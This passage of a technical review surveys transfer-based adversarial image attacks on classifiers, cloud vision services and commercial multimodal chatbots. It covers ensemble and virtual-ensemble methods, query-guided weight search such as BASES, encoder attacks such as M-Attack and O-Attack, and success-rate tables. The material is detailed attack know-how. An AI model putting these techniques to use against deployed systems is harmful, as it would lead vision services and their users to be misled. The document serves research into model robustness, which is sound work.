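Even without fine-tuning, adding noise to one network's weights beat equal averaging over four architectures on these victims, but did not beat SVRE. Fine-tuning added another 29 points. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, noise raised mean success from 43.1% to 57.4%, fine-tuning raised it to 79.0%, and SWAG raised it to 83.4%.

The fine-tuned network may be a better surrogate even without sampling around it. To first order, MBA's update is the same as SAM's, and SAM also improved transfer from single surrogates in Zhang and colleagues' tests. So not all of the large contribution from fine-tuning is evidence that having more models helps.

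MBA also beat the earlier Bayesian attack, with a mean success rate of 79.7% over five victims at 4/255, compared with 57.6%. Its advantage shrinks on transformers and adversarially trained models. At 8/255 it averaged 29.2% on four transformers, compared with 4.9% for the plain attack. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it reached only 11.0%, compared with 9.3%.

### The 2026 benchmark

The papers on virtual ensembles use different budgets, victims and numbers of steps. Wang and colleagues ran eight ensemble attacks in one setting, with momentum as the default, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They tested 13 models, including the four surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3. Success on the surrogates is weak evidence of transfer, so the last column below averages only the other nine models, four transformers and five defences. The first row, a plain momentum attack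 on ResNet-50, comes from another of their tests.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success on all 13 models (%) | Success on the other nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| Equal averaging | all four | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| AdaEA | all four | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| SVRE | all four | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| SMER | all four | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| Common Weakness Attack | all four | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| MBA | probably ResNet-50 | 74.1 | 63.0 |
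| LGV | probably ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 44.4 |
| Ghost Networks | probably ResNet-50 | 43.9 | 30.1 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, only AdaEA beat equal weighting, by 0.4 points on the nine unseen models, and nearly all of that lead comes from a single defence. These results do not support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the Common Weakness Attack outperform it. The Common Weakness Attack was nine points behind equal weighting. It had done much better in its original tests, where two of the six surrogates were adversarially trained, whereas Wang and colleagues' four surrogates are all ordinary networks.

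The entries marked "probably" are inferences. According to the table's caption, every attack used all four surrogates, but the results suggest that Ghost Networks and LGV did not. The first five ensemble attacks in the table all fooled Inception v3 at least 96% of the time, as expected for a model they attacked directly. LGV fooled it 80.6% of the time and Ghost Networks only 51.6%. LGV also did worse on ResNet-50 (91.4%) than on VGG-16 (97.2%), which makes sense if it attacked only retrained versions of ResNet-50. Using ResNet-50 alone is also the benchmark's stated default.

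The case is weaker for MBA, which fooled Inception v3 96.5% of the time, about as often as SMER did. But against NRP, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation, the five attacks that clearly used four surrogates all scored above 90%, while MBA scored 82.3%. The paper also describes MBA as sampling from the posterior of "the surrogate model", in the singular.

The benchmark may understate the success of the weaker virtual ensembles. LGV is designed to use one saved model per step, so a ten-step attack tries at most ten of its 40 models on each image, whereas Gubri and colleagues allowed 50 steps. For Ghost Networks, the benchmark reports 9.9% success against the transformer Swin, although the plain attack crafted on ResNet-50 scored 28.1% against Swin and Ghost Networks beat it on every other unseen model. The 9.9% looks like an error, but correcting it would not change the ranking unless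 the true figure were implausibly high.

### Can one model replace four?

If MBA did use only ResNet-50, one well-sampled model beat four real ones by about 11 points on the nine unseen models. The lead was larger on the transformers, where the average was 71.0% for MBA and 54.4% for equal averaging. This fits the idea that an attack on fixed weights overfits to them, and that a single network already contains many of the fragile patterns it shares with others. An attack on four trained networks can still overfit, because it uses the same four sets of weights at every step. The result fits less well with the idea that ensembles work mainly by covering many architectures.

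However, the comparison does not show that sampled models are more useful than real ones, because MBA's fine-tuning also changed the network. The LGV results more clearly separate the effect of changing the network from the effect of attacking many models. Of the 48 points that LGV gained over the original ResNet-50, 27 came with the averaged model and 21 from attacking the 40 models instead of their average.

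Equal averaging over four architectures is also a weak baseline. In the same benchmark, several attacks on a single unmodified ResNet-50 beat it without any virtual ensemble. L2T, which transforms the image, averaged 68.2% on the nine unseen models, and OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations, averaged 87.7%. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so some of these attacks may have used much more computation. The comparison also leaves open how well four architectures would do if the attacker used equally strong methods on each.

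Sampling around one set of weights cannot supply patterns that the original network never learned, and the available tests suggest that real variety would still help. Ghosts added nine points when the attacker already had five architectures, so neither source of variety made the other redundant. Li, Guo and colleagues added MobileNet as a second architecture to MBA and gained only 0.9 points with equal weights and 1.5 with SVRE, but success was already above 92%, which left little room to improve. A harder test would apply the same fine-tuning and sampling to four architectures and use victims that MBA rarely fools, such as adversarially trained networks or models trained on different images.

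## Adjusting the ensemble with a few queries to the victim

An attacker who can send the victim a few images and read its answers doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. In a hybrid attack, the attacker uses the surrogates to generate a perturbation and the victim's answers to adjust it. AdaEA and similar methods adjust the weight given to each surrogate by comparing the surrogates with one another, without using the victim's answers.

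Without surrogates, the attacker has to learn from queries alone how each pixel value affects the victim. One way is to query the victim with the value raised slightly, then with it lowered slightly. The difference gives that value's part of the gradient. ImageNet inputs can have about 270,000 values, so a single gradient would take more than half a million queries. With 20 surrogates, the attacker can compute the perturbation with an ordinary ensemble attack and use queries only to search for the best weight for each surrogate. Trying each weight a little higher and a little lower takes 40 queries. However, this limits the attacker to perturbations that the ensemble attack produces for some set of weights.

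### BASES: an ensemble attack inside a weight search

Cai and colleagues' version, BASES, has two nested loops. The inner loop attacks the surrogates with loss fusion for a fixed set of weights $w$, producing an image $x^*(w)$. It takes a fixed number of signed gradient steps, apparently ten, and uses no queries. The outer loop searches for weights whose $x^*(w)$ fools the victim. It first sends the victim the image produced with equal weights. If that image fails, BASES picks one surrogate and runs the inner attack twice, once with that surrogate's weight raised by $\eta$ and once with it lowered by $\eta$, rescaling the weights to sum to 1. It sends both images and keeps the weights and perturbation that gave the lower loss on the victim. It then moves to another surrogate, stopping as soon as any image succeeds.

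With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.005. Suppose the victim's loss is 1.8 when VGG-13 has a weight of 0.055 and 2.1 when it has 0.045. BASES keeps the higher weight and tests the next surrogate. The attacker needs the victim's class scores to calculate these losses, since a label alone would not show which of two failed images came closer to fooling the victim.

Cai and colleagues tested targeted attacks on up to 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They allowed 50 queries per image for BASES and 500 for TREMBA, GFCS and ODS (output diversified sampling). TREMBA trains a network on the surrogates to generate perturbations, then searches over that network's input. GFCS follows the gradient of one surrogate at a time. ODS tries directions derived from the surrogates.

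| Attack | Values searched | VGG-19: success (%) | Mean queries | DenseNet-121: success (%) | Mean queries | ResNeXt-50: success (%) | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 1,000 | 49.0 | 261 | 49.7 | 266 | 42.7 | 270 |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2 | 92 | 90.5 | 70 | 85.1 | 100 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1 | 101 | 95.2 | 76 | 92.9 | 86 |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9 | 3.0 | 99.4 | 1.8 | 99.7 | 1.8 |

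The averages for BASES seem to leave out the images it failed on. On VGG-19 the standard deviation is 5.4 queries, but it would be above 9 if each failure counted as 50. The average would then be about 4.9 queries per image, which is still very few.

GFCS is the fairest comparison for BASES because it had the same 20 surrogates, while TREMBA had only four. Cai and colleagues attribute their lead over GFCS to using every surrogate for every query, which makes the first image much stronger. On DenseNet-121, that first image, made with equal weights on all the surrogates, produced the target label 75.5% of the time, before any feedback from the victim.

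VGG-19 was harder to fool. In a test on 100 images, the success rate rose from 54% at the first query to 96% by the fiftieth. With ten surrogates, BASES reached 98% on DenseNet-121, and with 20 it reached 100% on both DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. With four surrogates, it did much worse on all three victims, although its success rate rose quickly with more queries.

The larger ensembles also included models with architectures closer to the victims'. The set of four contained a VGG but no DenseNet or ResNeXt. The set of ten added one of each, and the set of 20 added another VGG and another DenseNet. The improvement therefore comes partly from having more surrogates and partly from having more suitable ones, and this test doesn't show how much each contributes.

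Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with unknown models and a different set of labels. They made untargeted examples from 100 images at 12/255, and 91% succeeded, with an average of 2.9 queries. The reported figure for TREMBA in a similar experiment was eight queries. An attack succeeded if it changed the top label. The service usually returns about ten labels per image, so an attack could succeed by moving a related label from second place to first.

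The attack needs few queries, but each one takes substantial computation. Generating one query image on a consumer graphics card took about 18 seconds with 20 surrogates and 2.4 seconds with four.

### Other ways to combine surrogates with queries

Surrogates can also help an attacker who searches over the pixels, most simply by providing a starting point. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) first made a targeted example on an ensemble of local models and sent it to the victim. If it failed, they started an ordinary query attack from it, but still measured the perturbation budget from the original photograph. A failed example may still be closer to the target region than the photograph is.

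On CIFAR-10, this better starting point cut the average number of queries per successful example from 1,203 to 276 with one query attack, and from 1,091 to 340 with another. Some of the reduction came from the 63.6% of examples that transferred immediately. On ImageNet only 3.4% did, and the average fell from 18,797 queries to 14,430. The attacker still has to search the same enormous space.

Cai and colleagues also tried this approach. They crafted images with equally weighted surrogates, then ran a query attack called Square on the ones that failed. Square fooled DenseNet-121 on only 33.9% of those within 500 queries. The overall success rate was 83.8%, compared with 99.4% for BASES.

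Suya and colleagues assumed that the victim returns full class scores, though they expected the method to help even when the victim returns less information. The initial transfer test needs only the label.

Another option is to use a surrogate's gradient as a guess at the victim's. Suya and colleagues considered this but dropped it, because the two gradients were almost at right angles. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, found a way to use even a poor guess. Their method, P-RGF, estimates the victim's gradient by nudging the image in $q$ directions and recording how the loss $f$ changes:

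$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i, \qquad u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a small constant, $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and $r_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. $\lambda$ sets how much the attack relies on the surrogate, from 0, where it ignores the surrogate, to 1, where it uses the surrogate's gradient without estimating anything.

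Cheng and colleagues derived the best $\lambda$ from the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between the two gradients, which the attacker can estimate with some additional queries. For an image with $D$ values, the attacker should trust the surrogate completely when

$$\alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q - 1}{D + 2q - 2}$$

With $D = 270{,}000$ and 50 queries per estimate, this means a cosine of about 0.019 or more. Liu and colleagues measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of ImageNet models in 2016. Many surrogates would therefore pass. A surrogate's gradient can be nearly at right angles to the victim's and still be a better guide than 50 queries, because in so many dimensions 50 random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.014.

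P-RGF needs the victim's scores to compute its loss. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, its untargeted attacks succeeded 92.5% to 93.5% of the time with about 160 queries, but almost none of its targeted attacks succeeded within 500 queries.

ODS uses surrogates to choose which changes to an image to test on the victim. Most random changes barely affect a network's output, so testing them wastes queries. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, give each class a random positive or negative weight and compute, on a surrogate, the change that most raises the weighted sum of logits. The attacker adds or subtracts this change, queries the victim, and keeps the change if it helps. Changes computed on VGG-19 spread ResNet-50's outputs about ten times as widely as random noise did. Changes computed on random, untrained networks did not have this effect, so the method must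 rely on something that trained networks share.

With four surrogates, ODS cut the average number of queries for an existing score-based attack by a factor of two to three. It also works when the victim returns only a label. Tashiro and colleagues added it to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. The resulting median perturbation was about a third as large as that of the best competing label-only attacks.

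Later methods train a model on the surrogates before the attack begins. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns a distribution of perturbations from surrogates and adjusts part of it using the victim's outputs. DifAttack learns to separate an image's adversarial features from its visible content, and uses queries to optimise only the adversarial features.

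### How much the victim's answers steer the attack

BASES hardly changes the surrogates' weights, although Cai and colleagues attribute its success to its search over them. In 50 queries it can make 24 adjustments, each moving one weight by a tenth of its starting value. If BASES takes the surrogates in turn, it adjusts most of them only once, and the largest weight ends up at most about one and a half times the smallest. A successful attack on VGG-19 takes three queries on average, and after three queries BASES has changed only one surrogate's weight.

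The additional gradient steps may matter more. BASES keeps the better perturbation along with the better weights, and its pseudocode suggests that the next inner attack starts from that perturbation. If so, the image has gone through ten gradient steps by the first query and about 250 by the fiftieth. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks transfer much better when they run for longer, even without queries.

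In Cai and colleagues' own checks, success barely depended on the step size $\eta$, which they varied from 0.001 to 0.02, or on the order of the surrogates. Calculating the best direction for the weights from the victim's gradient worked about as well as finding it by queries. They take these results as a sign that their search is efficient and robust, but we would also expect them if the exact weights made little difference.

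The clearest evidence comes from the BASES attack on victims that return only labels. The researchers ran BASES against VGG-19, to which they had full access, and saved every perturbation it tried. They then tested these in the same order on each of six other models until one worked. On five of the six, almost every targeted attack eventually succeeded. The researchers used the victims' answers only to decide when to stop, not to adjust the ensemble's weights.

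Making several attempts can substantially raise the chance of success, even without steering. If three images each had an independent 54% chance of fooling the victim, at least one would succeed 90% of the time. The real gain is smaller because successive images from one attack are not independent. Even so, a fair test of steering has to give the unsteered attack the same number of attempts.

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks under the same query limits, including BASES, GFCS, ODS and the starting-point method of Suya and colleagues. One baseline weighted the surrogates equally and used queries only to check whether the current image fooled the victim. It outperformed the methods that refined their weights, and across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *TransferBench* found "little to no benefit" from refinement.

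The benchmark also exposes a problem with the earlier comparisons. Brau and colleagues report that most methods used three or four surrogates in their original tests, while BASES used 20. In the benchmark, attacks transferred well when the surrogates came from the same families as the victim, but success fell sharply when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that similar surrogates account for most of the reported gains. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' ensembles, which included close relatives of the victim.

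### When no weighting imitates the victim

BASES relies on the idea that some weighting of the surrogates behaves like the victim, at least near the attacked image. This is not literally true for typical ImageNet models. With loss fusion, the ensemble's gradient is a weighted sum of the surrogates' gradients, so no weights can reproduce a part of the victim's gradient that is absent from all the surrogates' gradients.

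Suppose 20 surrogates have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. Ten have a cosine of 0.01 with the victim's gradient and ten have a cosine of 0.04, the two ends of the range that Liu and colleagues measured. The best single surrogate gives the attacker a cosine of 0.04. Equal weights give

$$\frac{10 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.04}{\sqrt{20}} = 0.112$$

and the best possible weights, which are proportional to the cosines, give

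$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.01^2 + 10 \times 0.04^2} = 0.130$$

Even the best mixture of surrogates does not come close to imitating the victim. But an attack needs only partial alignment with the victim, and equal weights already provide most of the alignment a mixture can achieve. This may be why refining the weights added so little in TransferBench.

Weights matter more if one surrogate is much closer to the victim than the rest. If one surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the victim's and the other 19 have 0.02, equal weights give a cosine of 0.20 and the best weights give 0.51. But the best weights favour the close surrogate by 25 to 1, and BASES cannot get near that ratio in 50 queries with steps of 0.005. These figures describe only the gradients at one point, and models agree more over longer distances, so they roughly indicate the size of the effect but do not predict success.

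The attack is less effective if no surrogate resembles the victim. The saved perturbations often failed against only one victim, ViT-L-16, a large transformer. The success rate on it rose from 18% to 63%, and only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer of that type.

Adversarially trained victims are much harder still to fool. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran BASES with ten ordinary surrogates in untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. BASES fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 81.1% of the time, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 2.8% and an adversarially trained Swin-L only 1.3%.

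In another test, apparently with a larger perturbation budget, doubling the queries raised BASES's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 only from 13.8% to 14.1%. Square, which uses no surrogates, did better than BASES at 4/255, with success rates of 16.1% on the robust ResNet-50 and 8.7% on Swin-L. A search over pixels normally takes many more queries, but it doesn't depend on how closely surrogates resemble the victim.

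Changing the surrogates helped more. With adversarially trained surrogates, BASES reached a 12.6% success rate on Swin-L, ten times its previous rate, but its success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 17.9%. Djilani and colleagues also found that robust victims' gradients were more similar to those of robust surrogates, even with very different architectures.

Suya and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Against a robust victim, starting from examples made on ordinary surrogates reduced one query-based attack's queries by only 3.8%, while starting from examples made on robust surrogates reduced them by 20.5%. They tried all 31 ensembles possible with three ordinary and two robust surrogates, and none produced examples that transferred well to both kinds of victim. An attacker who doesn't know which kind they face could make one image on each kind of surrogate and send both.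 They could learn more from those two queries than from many small adjustments to the weights of a single ensemble.

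## Attacks on commercial vision services and multimodal models

Most of the victim models so far were research models trained on the same photographs as the surrogates. A commercial system's design is unknown and its training data is private. It uses its own labels, or no fixed labels if it answers in sentences.

### Four cloud vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They used 180 settings, each pairing one of nine attack algorithms with a single surrogate. The surrogates differed in architecture, depth, pretraining and training data. In each setting they altered the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, so each service received 36,000 images. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, and people could sometimes see the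 noise.

The services return several labels with confidence scores, and few of the labels match ImageNet's. For each class, Mao and colleagues listed the labels they would accept as correct, such as "sports" for a baseball, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if no accepted label for the true class remained. They also counted how often the service returned the class that the surrogate had predicted for the altered image.

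| Service | True class missing, average attack (%) | Surrogate's predicted class present, average attack (%) | True class missing, random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

The averages cover all the settings with ResNet surrogates, so they reflect what an attacker would get by picking one of those settings at random. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures. The confidence threshold, for instance, was 50% for Google and Amazon but 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

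The last column comes from a test that used no gradients. The researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full 0.1, and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate or they reached 1,000 tries. This noise did better than the average attack on every service. Its success rate averaged 29% across the four services, compared with about 21% for FGSM, one of the two best algorithms. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the overall ($L_2$) size of the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that much of the untargeted success at this budget comes from ordinary image damage, which random noise also caused in the 2016 test on five models.

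One laboratory finding held up well: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, and FGSM's average untargeted success was seven points above that of its ten-step version. Three others failed:

- Simpler surrogates did not transfer better. The depth of a ResNet made no difference in this task, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs by about eight points.
- VGG surrogates had no general advantage over other architectures.
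- A large gap between the logits of the wrong class and the runner-up did not reliably predict transfer. The same gap measured in probabilities, which depends less on the scale of the logits, did.

Mao and colleagues also dispute the claim that targeted examples almost never transfer, since all four services sometimes returned the surrogate's predicted class. But the attacker had not always chosen that class in advance, and there were only ten classes. The two algorithms designed for targeted attacks also produced fewer matches than most of the untargeted ones. These matches are weak evidence against the near-zero transfer rates that Liu and colleagues found for single surrogates in 2016.

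The choice of service and attack algorithm explained nearly 90% of the variation in untargeted success, while the surrogate's pretraining and training data explained only about 1%. The study did not test ensembles. The ensemble attacks on Clarifai and (with BASES) on Google Cloud Vision were evaluated with different definitions of success, so their success rates are not comparable with this study's.

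### Why an open encoder can stand in for a closed model

A multimodal model usually has an image encoder and a language model that generates an answer from the encoder's embeddings. If a perturbation makes the encoder represent a panda's face like a woman's, the language model will probably describe a woman. The attacker therefore needs surrogates only for the encoder. CLIP is a natural choice because it was trained on a very large collection of web images and captions, and many open multimodal models use it or a similar model as their encoder.

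Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, compared attacks on encoders with attacks on whole multimodal models. (Several of them had also worked on MI-FGSM.) The encoder attack maximised the distance between the embeddings of the altered image and the original:

$$\max_x \sum_k \left\|E_k(x) - E_k(x_{\text{nat}})\right\|_2^2$$

The other attack tried to make three open multimodal models produce a chosen sentence. The encoder attack made Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, misidentify the main object in 22% of images, compared with 10% for the other attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because encoders resemble one another more than language models do. The comparison is not entirely fair, because aiming for a particular sentence is harder than moving away from the original embedding. But *One Attack to Fool Them All* also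 cites Schaeffer and colleagues for the finding that attacks on vision-language models often transfer poorly to unseen ones.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* also measures how similar encoders are, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be one encoder's representation of an image, and each row of $Y$ another encoder's representation of the same image, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

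$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if both encoders arrange the images in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. An image attack needs no closer match than this, because it changes only the input.

On 1,000 captioned photographs, two CLIP encoders were substantially similar to the encoders of two open multimodal models, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Some layers shortly before the last were more similar than the last layer. Nobody outside the companies can compute CKA for a closed model, so outside researchers can only infer that closed encoders also resemble CLIP. The best evidence for this is that the attacks work.

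### From Bard to GPT-4o

Dong and colleagues made 100 untargeted examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using three surrogate encoders and the Common Weakness Attack with frequency changes. In September and October 2023, these images fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat refused another 30% because it detected the noise, while GPT-4V tended to give vague descriptions instead of refusing.

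Success on Bard seemed to rise with the number of encoders, from 0–5% with one to 10–15% with two and 20% with three. However, the test used only 20 images, so the best single encoder produced one success and all three together produced four.

In their scaling-law study, Liu and colleagues attacked 12 CLIP encoders together, using a picture of the target as the goal. The table shows the percentage of image descriptions in which each of three commercial models mentioned the target.

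| Target | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58 | 99 | 56 | 91 | 40 | 92 |
| Bird | 56 | 97 | 38 | 80 | 38 | 83 |
| Ship | 57 | 91 | 41 | 79 | 35 | 82 |
| Deer | 40 | 89 | 37 | 74 | 29 | 82 |
| Car | 22 | 52 | 18 | 42 | 16 | 50 |

The abstract's figure of over 90% for GPT-4o applies to three of the five targets at the larger perturbation budget. The choice of target mattered about as much as the budget, since GPT-4o mentioned the target more often when it was a cat at 8/255 than when it was a car at 16/255.

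Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which rejects an example if the judging model rates the image as badly corrupted. By that measure, the success rate at 8/255 was above 30% for most targets and rose with the number of encoders. They say that as the budget grows to 16/255 and beyond, the original image loses its influence and the attack turns into image generation. This is an exaggeration at 16/255, but a high success rate at a large budget may partly reflect a visible trace of the target.

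Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only three CLIP encoders in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their attack, M-Attack, changes the objective so that random crops of the altered image must resemble the target, instead of comparing only the whole images. When they compared whole images, the final image was closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst. This is the same overfitting seen with classifiers. Cropping reduces it because a pattern that works only on the whole image no longer scores well.

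With a perturbation limit of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. With a limit of 8/255, the rates were 82%, 46% and 5%. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%, so the ensemble still helped even when the attack used crops.

Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after the image has been encoded incorrectly by the same encoder that the ordinary versions use.

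### O-Attack and the models of 2026

*One Attack to Fool Them All*, from September 2026, introduces O-Attack, which uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack. It compares the images at several late layers instead of only the last, and also uses captions. Its objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mu_v + \lambda_v\sigma_v^2 + \alpha\left(-\mu_t + \lambda_t\sigma_t^2\right)$$

$\mu_v$ is the altered image's average similarity to the target image over all encoders and crops, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of that similarity. $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity to the target's caption minus the similarity to the original's caption. The constants set the weight of each part.

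The variance penalty counts against results that fit some encoders much better than others. If two encoders give similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09. If both give 0.5, the mean is the same but the variance is zero, so O-Attack scores the second result as better, while plain averaging scores the two equally.

The table gives targeted success rates at 16/255 on ten commercial models, using 1,000 images.

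| Victim | M-Attack (%) | O-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 84.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 70.6 |
| Mean | 36.2 | 77.1 |

At least four of the ten (Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiMo) have public weights, although the attack did not use them. The results table labels one victim Grok 4.3, but the paper's list of exact versions gives Grok 4.1 Fast. Of 14 other models, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite was the hardest to fool, at 49.2%.

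The attack succeeds less often with smaller perturbation budgets. Its mean success rate on the first six models in the table was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255, compared with 12.2%, 29.7% and 39.7% for M-Attack.

The newest models attacked were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a separate test of reasoning effort. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The paper does not test the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite are smaller models in their families, so the results on them may not apply to the largest ones.

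### Whether the objective matters more than the number of surrogates

Liu and colleagues urge researchers to run attacks with many surrogates instead of designing intricate algorithms for a few. The O-Attack results point the other way. These are mean success rates on the same six models at 16/255:

| Attack | CLIP encoders | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7 |
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0 |
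| O-Attack | 2 (two different pairs) | 70.3 and 74.9 |
| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4 |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2 |

With three encoders, replacing M-Attack with O-Attack added 42 points. O-Attack gained 21 points when it went from one encoder to three, and less than one more from a fourth. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also used a single CLIP encoder and succeeded about 70% of the time on the image search of the shopping sites Taobao and JD, and 53% of the time on Google's.

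The objective explains only part of the 42-point gap, because O-Attack also uses ten crops per step where M-Attack uses one. With three crops, O-Attack's success rate fell to 71.7%. Extra computation cannot explain the whole gap either, since another attack with the same encoders took longer per image (284 seconds against O-Attack's 245) but succeeded only 46.2% of the time.

O-Attack also applies dropout to its encoders at every step. This creates a virtual ensemble, much as Ghost Networks does, so the attack effectively uses more than its nominal three surrogates. Removing dropout lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 71.2%.

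The fourth encoder probably added little variety, because it has the same architecture as one of the others and its training data comes from the same family as another's. Its small gain therefore doesn't show that three encoders are enough. The best evidence for larger ensembles comes from two tests of the optimiser from the Bard study. With that study's small ensemble, it reached only 9% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test, while with Liu and colleagues' 12 encoders it averaged 86% over the five targets. However, the tests used different targets and measures of success, so the extra encoders may explain only part of the difference.

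An attacker with a handful of CLIP encoders seems to gain more from improving the objective than from adding a similar encoder. Running O-Attack on 12 varied encoders would test whether this gain adds to the gain from a larger, more varied ensemble.

### How another language model judges success

A multimodal model's answer has no class label to check, so researchers ask another language model to judge it. In the O-Attack and M-Attack tests, the victim describes both the altered image and the target image, and the judge scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success in the O-Attack tests, while Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for M-Attack. In the O-Attack judging instructions, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but are not very similar.

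M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, but the later test used a stricter threshold, so the drop does not show that OpenAI's models became much more robust. On Claude, the success rate rose from 29% on version 3.5 to 42.8% on Sonnet 4.6 despite the stricter threshold.

Li and colleagues also checked descriptions against keywords they had written for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions included at least one keyword or a close match for 82% of M-Attack's examples, about half or more of the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

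The O-Attack judge is also instructed to ignore fine details and to be lenient about extra information. These instructions matter because descriptions often mix the two images. When the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, several models described sheep looking out of a red vehicle, sometimes with the boat's Yamaha logo on it. Some called the picture surreal or digitally altered. A person reading such an answer might realise something was wrong, but the score does not account for this.

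The judge seems to rarely count unrelated descriptions as matches. Two older attacks scored only 0.6% and 2.1% on the same ten models, so chance matches can account for very little of O-Attack's 77.1%. The success rate still depends on the threshold, and at the strictest thresholds it approached zero on many models.

Asking models questions about the original images tests the attacks without relying on the similarity score. Across six commercial models, mean accuracy was 60.7% on unaltered images, 29.3% after M-Attack and 16.1% after O-Attack, so both attacks badly disrupt image recognition. The gap between the two attacks is much smaller here than in the targeted comparison, which suggests that O-Attack's main advantage is in making models describe the chosen target.

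## The argument that many models are safer than one

An operator worried about transfer attacks could run five models instead of one and combine their answers. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

- An attack seldom fools any single model.
- Different models fail on different inputs.
- The attacker can't optimise one perturbation against all the models at once.

If all three conditions hold, a perturbation that fools one model will usually not fool the others, and a vote or an average of their outputs will correct the mistake.

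Transfer attacks challenge every premise of the argument. They make single models fail more often, sometimes well over half the time. An attack on a surrogate ensemble also searches for perturbations that make many models fail, so it produces the shared failures that the argument assumes are rare. The attacker can use public models in place of the operator's, so keeping the operator's models secret helps only to the extent that attacks fail to transfer.

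### The arithmetic of a vote

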